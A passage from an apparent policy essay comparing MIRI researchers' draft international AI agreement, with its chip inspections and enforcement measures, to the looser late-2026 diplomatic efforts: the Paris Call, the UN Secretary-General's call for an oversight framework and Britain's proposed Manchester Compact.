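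Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a more demanding arrangement. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant features on the chips might allow fewer inspections and let the chips be used for more purposes.

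The draft's enforcement measures also go well beyond those of the zones. Members would offer cooperative countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could put pressure on others with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, members could disrupt dangerous AI projects. That might deter a small country, but trying to disrupt a major power's data centres could start a conflict.

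Other governments might also object to following rules that two states can change without them. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can adapt quickly. Speed matters when thresholds go out of date, but the consensus rule that lets either leader block an inspection would also let that leader block a ruling against itself. It would be better for an independent panel to publish its findings on any member, including the two leaders, and for the council to then decide how to respond.

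Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would also delay useful AI, give up the American lead, burden industry and risk leaks of sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if developers build it too soon. Someone who considers that unlikely will probably find the drawbacks too great. The agreement also depends on political support that did not exist in 2025, so Scher and colleagues suggest introducing it in stages.

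### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are discussing much looser commitments. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call could be useful if the signatories set up a working channel for the warnings, since a later agreement would need one.

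Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline is ambitious compared with the thirteen years the Treaty of Pelindaba took to enter into force.

Britain has the most specific plan for bringing the main powers together. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Australia, which all have experience of a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

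The compact's announced subjects don't include limits on training compute, but independent checks could include compute declarations if governments wanted. Britain may find it hard to press other countries for such checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain could be asking other countries to accept checks that its own companies don't yet face.
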